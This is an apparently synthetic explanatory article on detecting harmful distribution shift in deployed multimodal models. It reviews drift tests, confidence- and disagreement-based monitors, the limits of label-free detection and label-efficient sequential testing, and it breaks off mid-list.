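# Monitoring multimodal AI models after deployment when their inputs change

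## What does a deployment monitor do, and what can shift?

A multimodal AI model takes more than one kind of input, or modality. These are usually images and text, and some models add audio or readings from a robot's sensors. Before release, developers test the model on cases whose correct answers they know. After release (deployment), the model receives inputs that nobody has checked, and in most settings nobody records whether its outputs were right. A deployment monitor is a procedure that tracks the model's inputs, internal states or outputs during use and raises an alarm when they suggest a failure. Researchers have built such monitors for medical imaging, robots, cars and chat assistants. It is less clear whether one design can serve such different tasks, or what evidence would justify relying on a monitor once the inputs have drifted from those its designers used to tune it.

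### Three kinds of model

The simplest kind of multimodal model matches images to descriptions. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studies one called PathGen-CLIP, which sorts microscope images of tissue. The user supplies an image and two sentences, one describing a patch of tumor and the other a patch of normal tissue. One part of the model turns the image into a list of 512 numbers, and another part does the same for each sentence. The model then measures how similar the image's list is to each sentence's list. If the similarity is s₁ for the tumor sentence and s₂ for the normal one, the probability of a tumor is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), and the model chooses the description with the higher probability.

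Other vision-language models write their answers. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of them join an image encoder to a language model through a small connector, which translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) asked four small models of this kind to identify the animals in pictures from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the field. A model that writes can go wrong in more ways than one that picks from two sentences. It may refuse or hedge, or it may give the Latin name of a species that does not exist, which the four models did in 5.9 to 9.6% of responses when they had no list of candidates to choose from.

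A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates one such model, ABot-M0, which controls a single robot arm. The model outputs a long series of small movements, so a failure can build up over many steps and may become clear only after the attempt ends.

### Score, threshold and response

A monitor computes a score, compares it with a threshold and triggers a response when the score falls on the wrong side. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, use one of the simplest versions. The score is the highest probability that an image classifier assigns to any class. The system accepts the prediction if the score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. They set the threshold on ordinary images, aiming to accept 80% of them.

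Their small example shows how this can go wrong when the image changes. The system accepts an answer if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.8. On a clean image, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the system accepts the answer. On an altered copy, the probability falls to 0.6, so the system rejects the answer even though it is still correct. Accuracy alone would not show this change. On a second image, the classifier gives a correct answer with probability 0.6 for the clean version, which the system rejects, and a wrong answer with probability 0.8 for the altered version, which the system accepts.

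The response to an alert can be a request for a new picture, a referral to a person or an emergency stop. In their review of safety practice, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) want developers to write down before release what happens immediately after an alert, how staff assess its impact and how they fix the cause.

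Wei and colleagues' monitor judges single cases, whereas a stream monitor tests many cases together for a change in the overall flow. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a statistical test that compares one batch of data from before release with one from after it. The test computes a number that measures how far the two batches differ and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a critical value. Dolin, Li and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that the data have changed at all from the hypothesis that performance has dropped by more than a stated tolerance τ, that is, M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after release. A shift that meets the second condition is a harmful shift.

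The two types of monitor miss different things. A stream monitor may show that a model has become worse this month without identifying any wrong answers, while a single-case monitor may not detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90%, because most of the answers look the same as before.

Testing the second hypothesis directly requires labels. A label is the correct answer for a case, supplied by a person or by a later outcome, and Dolin and colleagues describe labels after release as often delayed, costly or unavailable. To label a tissue image, a pathologist has to read it, which is the work the hospital hoped to reduce by buying the model. Someone also has to look through camera-trap pictures, and the cameras are often in places without a reliable connection. A robot's outcome may be visible without anyone labeling it, but only after a failure such as dropping a cup has already happened.

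### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers tested a model or monitor and the data it receives in use. The textbook cases differ in which part of the joint distribution of the input x and the correct answer y changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Guan and Zhou's tissue images, for example, come from five hospitals. Three share a type of scanner and the other two each have their own, but the scanner does not affect whether the tissue contains a tumor. Such a shift does not always harm the model, which did no worse on one of the two new scanners. Hodge and colleagues give examples for cameras, such as a model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night, a lens that begins to blur, or more fog than the designers allowed for. In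 medicine, the text can change as well as the images. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that hospitals differ in their reporting conventions as well as in their X-ray equipment and patients.

A change in the mix of cases is harder to spot, because every single input may look familiar. Dolin and colleagues' example is the flu season: more patients have flu, but flu looks the same as ever. In symbols p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, which is label shift. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, examined a related change in questions about photographs. Some questions mislead, because the scene suggests an object that is absent, say a remote control in a room with a television. If a model's error rate is constant within the misleading questions and within the rest, its total error is a straight line,

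error = e₀ + R·d,

where d is the share of misleading questions, e₀ the error when there are none and R the extra error that a misleading question brings. Lines for two models can cross, and then the better model at one value of d is the worse one at another. Among 18 models, the ranking by error on questions about random objects had almost nothing to do with the ranking on objects that the scene suggests (a rank correlation of −0.15). An operator could pick the best model on a public leaderboard and end up with a poor one, without any individual photograph being unusual.

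In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. New clinical guidelines can cause this. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing dataset shift, gives the example of sepsis, whose definition changed from the SIRS criteria, based on signs of inflammation, to the SOFA criteria, based on organ failure. The same patient record can count as sepsis under one definition but not the other. A monitor that tracks only inputs and outputs can't detect a pure case of concept drift, because neither has changed. Someone has to supply new labels or know that the definition changed.

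Multimodal models add two further possibilities. The first is that one modality degrades or disappears while the others continue. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, list sensor failure, incomplete data collection and privacy limits among the causes. They trained models on text and images together and then removed the images, in 27 combinations of model design and dataset. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false positives, fell by 4.74 points on average, ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the model also did worse than one trained on text alone, so part of the drop comes from joint training and not from the missing information. Sui and colleagues also compared the dominant input directions in the layers that combine image and text with those in the text-only model. The drop tended to be larger when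 the two sets of directions had rotated further apart (a correlation of 0.91 across the 27 combinations).

The effect of a corrupted input depends on its modality. For ten models that handle text, video and audio, *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports an average decline in performance of 22% when the text is corrupted, 7% for vision and at most 1% for audio. A monitor for these models should therefore give more weight to a garbled transcript than to a dead microphone.

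Finally, the pairing between modalities can change. Oh and colleagues include this in "joint shift", where images and text both change and the relationship between them may change too. Most multimodal models learn from data in which the modalities agree, as *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) observes, and they may struggle when one contradicts another. If a hospital's software attached one patient's report to another patient's X-ray, a monitor that checks images and text separately would pass both, because each is ordinary on its own.

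### Counting a monitor's errors

Two rates describe how well a monitor judges single cases. The detection rate is the share of failures on which it raises an alarm; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure on which it raises an alarm. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a monitor flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is only about 47% (80 of 170). With a stricter threshold, the monitor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

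For a monitor that tests a stream of data, the natural error rate to measure is the chance that it ever raises an alarm without a harmful shift. Repeated testing makes this chance much larger than the false alarm rate of a single test. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run daily on fresh, independent data, has about a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days.

A designer can set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set (cases set aside for this purpose) to keep an error rate within a known bound. For example, a designer could score 19 cases on which the model succeeded, with higher scores indicating more suspicion, and use the highest score as the threshold. If the model also succeeds on a new case, and that case is exchangeable with the other 19, then each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. Exchangeable means that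 any of the 20 could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. The new case exceeds the threshold only if its score is the highest, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or less if scores can tie. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is or how its scores are distributed. More generally, with n successful cases and the k-th highest score as the threshold, the bound is k/(n + 1). The tenth-highest of 199 scores also gives a bound of 5%, and that threshold depends less on any single unusual case. A bound of 1% requires at least 99 successful cases.

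The guarantee covers only successes, so a monitor that drew its scores at random would satisfy it while missing about 95% of the failures. It also holds only on average over all possible calibration sets. If cases are independent, a particular set of 19 has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of producing a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

Exchangeability is the bigger worry here, because distribution shift tends to break it. If a new scanner raises every score, nearly every correct answer could set off an alarm, while a scanner that lowers them may cause the monitor to miss failures. Careful work specifies where the assumption should hold. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026), which relies on this kind of calibration set, claims exchangeability for held-out rows or blocks of its data, but explicitly not for a person outside the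 data.

### What shift costs in practice

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is a large study of how much performance models lose in use, though it covers only text. Seegmiller and Preum built a framework called LENS from English prompts that real users sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by month, by type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light use) and by place. This gave 192 settings in which a model trained on one group of prompts answered prompts from another. They trained 81 models, using 27 training sets and three base models, and tested them on 57,600 prompts, 100 for each combination of setting and base model. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts like the test prompts, and judged which were better.

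On average, models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with their rivals. This figure is not a fall in accuracy, and a model could lose most of its comparisons while still giving usable answers. Models facing later months lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, whereas those facing other user groups or places lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%. Some of that gap may come from the design, since the rival in the comparison over time drew on a period that included the older model's months.

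The amount of shift does not explain the split either. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, prompts from different periods scored 0.54 and prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, compared with 0.96 for random samples of the prompts. Losses were twice as high across user groups as across periods, even though the user groups' prompts were more alike.

Oh and colleagues found a steadier pattern in models that take images. They tested four LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024 on unfamiliar pictures, questions in other languages, or both. Performance fell as the shift grew, and fell furthest when image and text changed together.

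Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on a natural change in inputs, from clean photographs to camera-trap images of the same set of species. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 34.2% for Qwen3-VL 8B, the best of the four text-writing models, and by 11.5 to 16.3 points for the other three. BioCLIP, an image-text matcher built for biology, was far more accurate but still fell 18 points, from 89% to 71%. These models are small enough that they could run inside a camera, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

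*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy losses of 20 to 30% for most of ten older models. They selected the hardest images because two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had both flagged them as atypical, so the figure probably overstates the loss in ordinary use.

Some input changes reduce a robot model's success rate much more than others. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes a standard set of robot tasks and alters the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and four other things. ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, according to *RoboSeed*, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. Its success rate is 94.92% with changed lighting but 65.67% with a changed camera viewpoint. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the success rate of another robot model, w²VLA, falls by 1.6 percentage points when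 the lighting changes and by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moves.

Vision-language models that answer questions show something similar. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 133 image alterations to 11 models from four families. On a test of visual understanding, most of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by a point or less. Strong darkening, which anyone would notice, lowered it by 1.6 points on average. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points, and some resampling and distortion effects reduced it by up to 34. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 alterations at their most severe setting.

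## Can a monitor tell harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels?

A monitor can sometimes tell harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels, but only by assuming something about how the inputs relate to the correct answers. Detecting that the inputs have changed is much easier, and many operators settle for using drift in the input features as a stand-in for lost performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the two correlate only weakly.

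### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines input monitoring as a stream test that uses only the inputs. The test compares a recent sample with a reference sample, typically from a period when the model worked well.

The monitor usually makes this comparison on embeddings because raw pixels are a poor basis for it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. PathGen-CLIP, for example, computes 512 numbers for each tissue image. A month of images becomes a cloud of points, one per image, and the monitor measures how much the new cloud differs from the old one.

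Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing similarity within each cloud to similarity between them. A function k, called a kernel, gives a value near 1 for two points close together and near 0 for two points far apart. If x and x′ are random points from the reference sample, and y and y′ are random points from the recent one, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.4. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the operator needs a critical value. One way to get it is to pool the two samples, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recompute MMD each time. A real value above 95% of the shuffled ones is then unlikely to be chance.

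The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far new points lie from the center of the old cloud, in units of the old cloud's spread, so a small move counts as large if the reference images hardly vary in that direction.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and test it on inputs held back from training. A common measure of its success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen new input a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

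None of these calculations uses the correct answers. If the embeddings come from a separate network, the calculations do not use the deployed model either. Two models that read the same images then get the same shift score, even if only one has started to fail.

### When images and captions stop matching

Suppose a model receives 500 photos of cats and 500 of dogs, each with the right caption. Later, a software fault shuffles the captions. The number of photos and captions of each kind stays the same, but about half of the captions are now wrong. A test of the images alone or the captions alone compares two identical distributions, so it will not raise an alarm more often than its ordinary false-alarm rate.

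The test must include both embeddings, but some joint tests would still miss the change. If a is 1 for a cat photo and −1 for a dog photo, and b codes the caption in the same way, then a and b each average zero before and after the fault, so comparing averages finds nothing. A logistic classifier that uses a weighted sum of a and b does no better than guessing. The fault changes the product a·b, which was always 1 before and averages zero afterward. A monitor therefore needs a test that responds to combinations of image and caption, such as MMD with a suitable kernel on the joined embeddings. It could also track the similarity between each image and its caption, which models like PathGen-CLIP compute anyway.

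*Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) compares groups of real face photographs with closely matched age and gender distributions but differences in how gender varied with age. A test of gender alone had essentially no power to detect this, while a joint test gave a p-value below 0.05 in nearly every repetition. Joint tests also vary in power. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) includes one comparison where only the dependence between variables changed. One version of MMD was far more powerful than all the other tests, while another version, which used a smaller sample, was among the weakest.

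*Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (2025) argues that pure pairing shifts require a rather specific pattern, and that differences in real data will usually show up in at least one variable on its own. That seems right for gradual changes in patients or equipment, but it is less reassuring for software faults, which can scramble the links between records while leaving every record intact.

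Some evidence comes from paired body signals. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) combines an electrocardiogram with an optical pulse reading. Using both improved drift detection substantially over either alone, but most of the gain came from cases in which the two signals disagreed. When they agreed, the combination did slightly worse than the better single signal.

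### Combining metadata, images and outputs

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) introduced a monitor of the same name for AI models that read chest X-rays. The monitor uses three sources of data. The first is metadata, such as the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray and the maker of the machine. The second is image features, which come from a network trained to compress X-rays into a short list of numbers. The third is the probability that the deployed model assigns to each finding.

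Every day, CheXstray compares the last 30 days with a reference period, one feature at a time. For numerical features it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and for categorical features it uses a chi-squared statistic. It then rescales each result by its usual mean and spread and takes a weighted sum. A feature's weight is the strength of its correlation with the model's performance on validation data, so CheXstray needs labels only before release.

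Soin and colleagues tested CheXstray on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using 2013 as the reference and 2014 as the simulated deployment. In one test, they simulated a broken filter that lets side-view X-rays through to a model trained on frontal ones. The model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and CheXstray's score, which falls as the data drift, dropped to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. When they added children's X-rays, the score fell much more sharply than performance did. They still consider an alarm appropriate in that case, because such models typically are not cleared for use on children.

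Soin and colleagues' main experiment is less convincing. They replaced the 2014 X-rays with cases the model found hard, meaning sick patients it scored low and healthy ones it scored high. CheXstray's score fell along with the model's performance. But choosing cases by the model's scores changes the distribution of those scores, which is one of the things CheXstray measures. They also derived the weights from validation data to which they had added hard cases. Without the weights, the curves for different degrees of difficulty lay close together.

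The team next tested a naturally occurring shift. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) applied a successor called MMC+ to all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. Its drift score rose in mid-March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the state, and never came back down. The model became worse at detecting enlarged hearts and better at detecting lung opacity, while its performance on some other findings both rose and fell.

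Merkow and colleagues set an alarm threshold in advance and counted how often performance stayed within three standard deviations of its earlier average. For enlarged hearts, it did so in 71% of the 30-day windows below the threshold and 5% of those above it. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 100% and 89%, and for collapsed lungs both were 100%. The measure counts improvements as deviations, so the figure for lung opacity fell from 83% to 10% even though the model had become better at detecting it. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of changes in performance. The evidence for sensitivity comes from one event at one hospital, and successive windows share 29 of their 30 days.

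The metadata did help explain the worst decline. Starting around June 2020, the share of X-rays taken front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger on these images, so an enlarged heart is harder to recognize. An operator who knew this could look for the problem in those images.

MMC+ also avoids a common source of false alarms by tracking the size of a difference instead of its statistical significance. With thousands of images, even a tiny difference can be highly significant. When Merkow and colleagues ran standard tests on the same data, including one based on MMD, the p-values regularly crossed the alarm threshold without any substantial shift.

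Neither version tests whether images are paired with the right metadata. Soin and colleagues call their score "multi-modal concordance", but it measures agreement between new and old data. If a fault attached patients' metadata to the wrong X-rays, the distribution of every feature would stay the same. The model's outputs would also stay the same, because the model takes only the image as input.

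### Two new hospitals with opposite results

Guan and Zhou offer the clearest example of a large shift that did no harm. They ran PathGen-CLIP, without retraining, on tissue images from the public Camelyon17 collection. The three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference (33,560 images). One new hospital has a Hamamatsu scanner (34,904 images) and the other has a Philips scanner (85,054 images). From each new hospital, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half with tumors and half without.

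To put the shift scores on a common scale, they also drew 20 batches from the reference hospitals and used their average distance from the full reference set as the baseline. Both new hospitals had MMD and Wasserstein scores about 25 times the baseline. The AUC of a classifier separating old from new images was about double its baseline, which means almost perfect separation, since guessing gives 0.5.

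PathGen-CLIP's AUC for detecting tumors fell by about 0.25 at the Hamamatsu hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the Philips hospital. The size of the shift did not predict this difference. One measure, the Mahalanobis distance, was larger where the model improved (about 270 times the baseline) than where it failed (about 130 times).

The multiples are less alarming than they sound, because Guan and Zhou compare the baseline batches with the same set the batches come from. This keeps the baseline distances small, so almost any new scanner would produce a large ratio. Still, an operator using any of these four scores would have raised the alarm at both hospitals.

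The result differs from the steady decline that Oh and colleagues found in LLaVA models as the shift grew, but the two findings are compatible. Oh and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much the relevance of a model's answers can fall, which depends on how far the inputs and outputs have moved. This bound doesn't imply that relevance will fall at all.

Guan and Zhou then turned to the model's confidence. Let pᵢ be the probability of a tumor that the model assigns to image i. Their confidence-based degradation index for n images is

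CDI = (2/n) · Σ |pᵢ − 0.5|.

An image with a tumor probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.47 contributes 0.06. The index is 1 if the model is certain about every image and 0 if it gives every image a probability of 0.5. A second version, which uses entropy as the measure of uncertainty, gave the same pattern.

The confidence index was 0.05 to 0.06 lower than in the reference set in every batch from the Hamamatsu hospital, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher in every batch from the Philips hospital. A rule that raises an alarm when confidence falls would have classified all 40 batches correctly. The rule has to use the direction of the change, because confidence changed more at the Philips hospital, where nothing went wrong.

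But the 40 batches amount to little more than two observations. Twenty batches of 5,000 make 100,000 images, more than either hospital supplied, so the batches must share images. Within each hospital, they also all come from the same scanner and staining process. Two hospitals are enough to show that a large shift need not be harmful, but not to show how often falling confidence accompanies falling performance. A signal unrelated to performance would have been right about both hospitals one time in four by chance.

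The index also does not have to follow the AUC. If every probability moved halfway toward 0.5, the index would halve, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the images would not change. A scanner that makes tumors look like healthy tissue would be more dangerous. The model might then give them tumor probabilities of 0.02, and the index would rise as the model missed more cancers. The balanced batches also keep the share of tumors fixed. In a real hospital that share varies, and if the model is more confident about healthy tissue than about tumors, the index will vary with it.

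Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence to estimate accuracy itself. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 labeled images. Their method sets a threshold so that exactly 100 of those images have a confidence score below it. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabeled images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is much broader evidence for confidence as a signal than two hospitals can provide, although Garg and colleagues stress that the method must fail for some kinds of shift. (Whether confidence can pick out individual wrong answers is a separate question.)

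### Disagreement among sampled models

A single model can be confidently wrong, so D3M looks at whether other plausible models would give the same answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed it to raise an alarm only for shifts that lower performance. It has three stages:

1. **Training.** The model's last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class, where an ordinary model would produce one fixed set of scores. This distribution is called a posterior. The model's official answer is the class with the highest average probability.
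2. **Calibration.** D3M takes m unlabeled inputs from familiar data and samples K sets of answers from the posterior. For each set, it computes the share of inputs on which the sampled answer differs from the official one, and it keeps the highest share. It repeats this many times with different inputs.
3. **Deployment.** D3M computes the same number for m new inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches the top α of the calibration values, for example the top 10%.

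Suppose m is 50 and the most dissenting set of answers usually differs from the official ones on 3 or 4 inputs, reaching 6 in only one calibration round in ten. With α at 10%, a new batch with 9 disagreements triggers an alarm. The monitor does not need the training data after release, which helps when those data are private medical records. Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during deployment.

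Nguyen and colleagues' theory covers an idealized, two-class version of D3M. It assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which rules out concept drift. Under that assumption, if the deployed model has become worse, at least one model that fits the training data must disagree with it more often than before, because the true rule is one such model.

An alarm depends on the reverse, that more disagreement means more errors, and the theory has a gap here. Nguyen and colleagues derive this for cases where disagreement has risen by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error rate on the original data and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But "these two models disagree" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the condition can never hold once the inputs have shifted. D3M's guarantee against false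 alarms therefore covers only shifts in which no well-fitting alternative model disagrees more than before. A shift that leaves the deployed model's accuracy intact could still fall outside that guarantee.

They also describe a blind spot, which occurs when plausible models disagree with the deployed one at least as much on familiar data as on new data. The detection rate is then no better than roughly the false-alarm rate. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives fit the data as well as it does.

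The experiments are therefore the main reason to believe that D3M works. Three of the datasets contain shifts known to be harmful: heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10) and Camelyon17. The table shows the average share of batches of 50 inputs that each method flagged, with α set to 10%.

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
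|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The CIFAR-10.1 column shows the opposite problem from the one at the Philips hospital. The model did worse on the new photographs, but they look so much like the old ones that the two input tests flagged almost none of the batches. D3M and Detectron flagged most of them. D3M's results varied widely on the heart disease records, however, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With only 10 inputs per batch, its detection rate was 38% on those records, 40% on CIFAR-10.1 and 89% on Camelyon17.

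Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test a harmless shift. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on successive half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the change. The evidence that D3M distinguishes harmful from harmless shifts better than the other methods therefore comes largely from one harmless shift in one set of records.

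Camelyon17 could have supplied another, but Nguyen and colleagues used it only as an example of harm. None of their experiments tested the pairing of images with text. D3M compares class labels, so a model that writes free text would need a different definition of disagreement.

### The same inputs with different correct answers

Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels requires assumptions, however good the statistics. Suppose a model classifies every patient with a cloudy chest X-ray as sick and every patient with a clear one as healthy. Before release, 500 of 1,000 patients are sick. Of the sick patients, 450 have cloudy X-rays, and so do 150 of the healthy ones. The model is wrong about those 150 healthy patients and the 50 sick patients with clear X-rays, so its error rate is 20%.

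After release, 780 of 1,000 X-rays are cloudy. One explanation is that an outbreak has raised the number of sick patients to 800, but the disease looks the same on X-rays (label shift). Then 720 sick patients and 60 healthy ones have cloudy X-rays, and the model makes 60 + 80 = 140 errors, so its error rate has fallen to 14%.

The other explanation is that cloudy X-rays have become more common for some other reason, while the proportion of patients who are sick within each X-ray type has not changed (covariate shift). Three quarters of patients with cloudy X-rays are still sick, and so are one in eight of those with clear ones. The model is now wrong about 195 cloudy X-rays and about 28 clear ones, an error rate of 22%. The monitor receives the same 780 cloudy and 220 clear X-rays under both explanations, although the model has improved under the first and deteriorated under the second.

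Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption about the shift that fixes how those inputs relate to their correct answers. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old data, including labels, and of the distribution of the new inputs. Collecting more unlabeled inputs does not help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution but cannot show how those inputs should be labeled.

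The limit applies equally to monitors of outputs. A fixed model's answers and confidence depend only on its inputs, and so does the disagreement among models sampled from its posterior. If the inputs are the same in both cases, all of these are the same too. Each method works only where its own assumption holds:

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input-shift tests | Large changes in the inputs cause errors and small ones do not | A new scanner changes every image but not the model's accuracy |
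| CheXstray and MMC+ | The correct answers for given inputs stay the same, and features that tracked performance before release still do | Performance improves as the data drift |
| Confidence index | The model becomes less confident when it makes more errors | The model is confidently wrong |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of answers below the old threshold still equals the error rate | A shift changes confidence and accuracy by different amounts |
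| D3M | The correct answers for given inputs stay the same, and plausible models disagree where the deployed one is wrong | All the sampled models make the same mistake |

A second model trained to predict errors has to remain accurate on the new inputs, and checking that requires labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one such method, by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which uses a trained error estimator in place of the true error.

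Knowledge from outside the data can support an assumption about which kind of shift has occurred. A hospital that knows about a flu outbreak has some reason to expect label shift, and one that has just bought a scanner has reason to expect covariate shift. Garg and colleagues note that under either assumption, accuracy can be estimated by reweighting the old labeled cases to match the new data. For covariate shift, though, the new inputs must lie within the range of the old ones, and images from a new scanner may not. In Guan and Zhou's study, a simple classifier could separate the new hospitals' images from the old ones almost perfectly, which leaves few old cases similar enough to reweight.

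In the X-ray example, a few labels would help more than any of these methods. If a radiologist checked 50 of the cloudy X-rays, they would find about 46 sick patients under the first explanation and about 37 or 38 under the second.

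## How few labels are enough to show that performance has dropped?

About 40 labels can be enough to show that a model's error rate has risen to 30% when the operator accepts at most 15%. If the error rate has risen only to 17%, the same kind of test needs about 2,000. The size of the drop in performance matters most, but the number of labels needed also depends on how often the operator checks, how well they know the model's normal error rate and which cases they label.

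### Checking often without constant false alarms

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with every independent test and reaches 64% after 20 tests at the 5% level. The problem remains when checks reuse earlier data, as they usually do. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream of up to 1,000 observations and computed a standard lower bound on its average, with an intended error rate of 10%. The bound failed about as often as intended when they checked it once, but when they checked it continuously, the chance that it had failed at some point soon exceeded 10%.

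The simplest remedy is to divide the error budget among the checks, so that with a budget of 5%, 20 checks run at 0.25% each. An operator who doesn't know how many checks there will be has to divide the budget over an unlimited number of them. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, check number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), so the tenth check runs at only 0.03%. Dividing the budget wastes evidence because it ignores how much data successive checks share.

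Other tests stay valid no matter how often the results are checked. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test as a series of bets that the model is no longer good enough. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 15%. The betting starts with an imaginary dollar. Each labeled error multiplies the money by 1.85, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average factor is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the money does not grow on average. At lower error rates, it tends to shrink.

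The chance that the money in such a game ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check after every label and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift (its stream false-alarm probability). If the true error rate is 30%, the money typically grows by about 7% per label and reaches $20 after about 42 labels.

### Supervised risk monitoring

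Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the model's performance in use with its performance before release. The risk is the model's average loss, which for a classifier can simply be its error rate. Their method, which later papers call supervised risk monitoring, uses five quantities:

- The source risk is the model's true risk on data like those from before release.
- The running risk is its average true risk over all the cases since release.
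- The tolerance is the increase that the operator is willing to accept.
- The upper bound U is a value that the source risk probably does not exceed, given the calibration labels.
- The lower bound L is a value that the running risk probably never falls below. The monitor updates it as labels arrive, and it stays valid under repeated checks.

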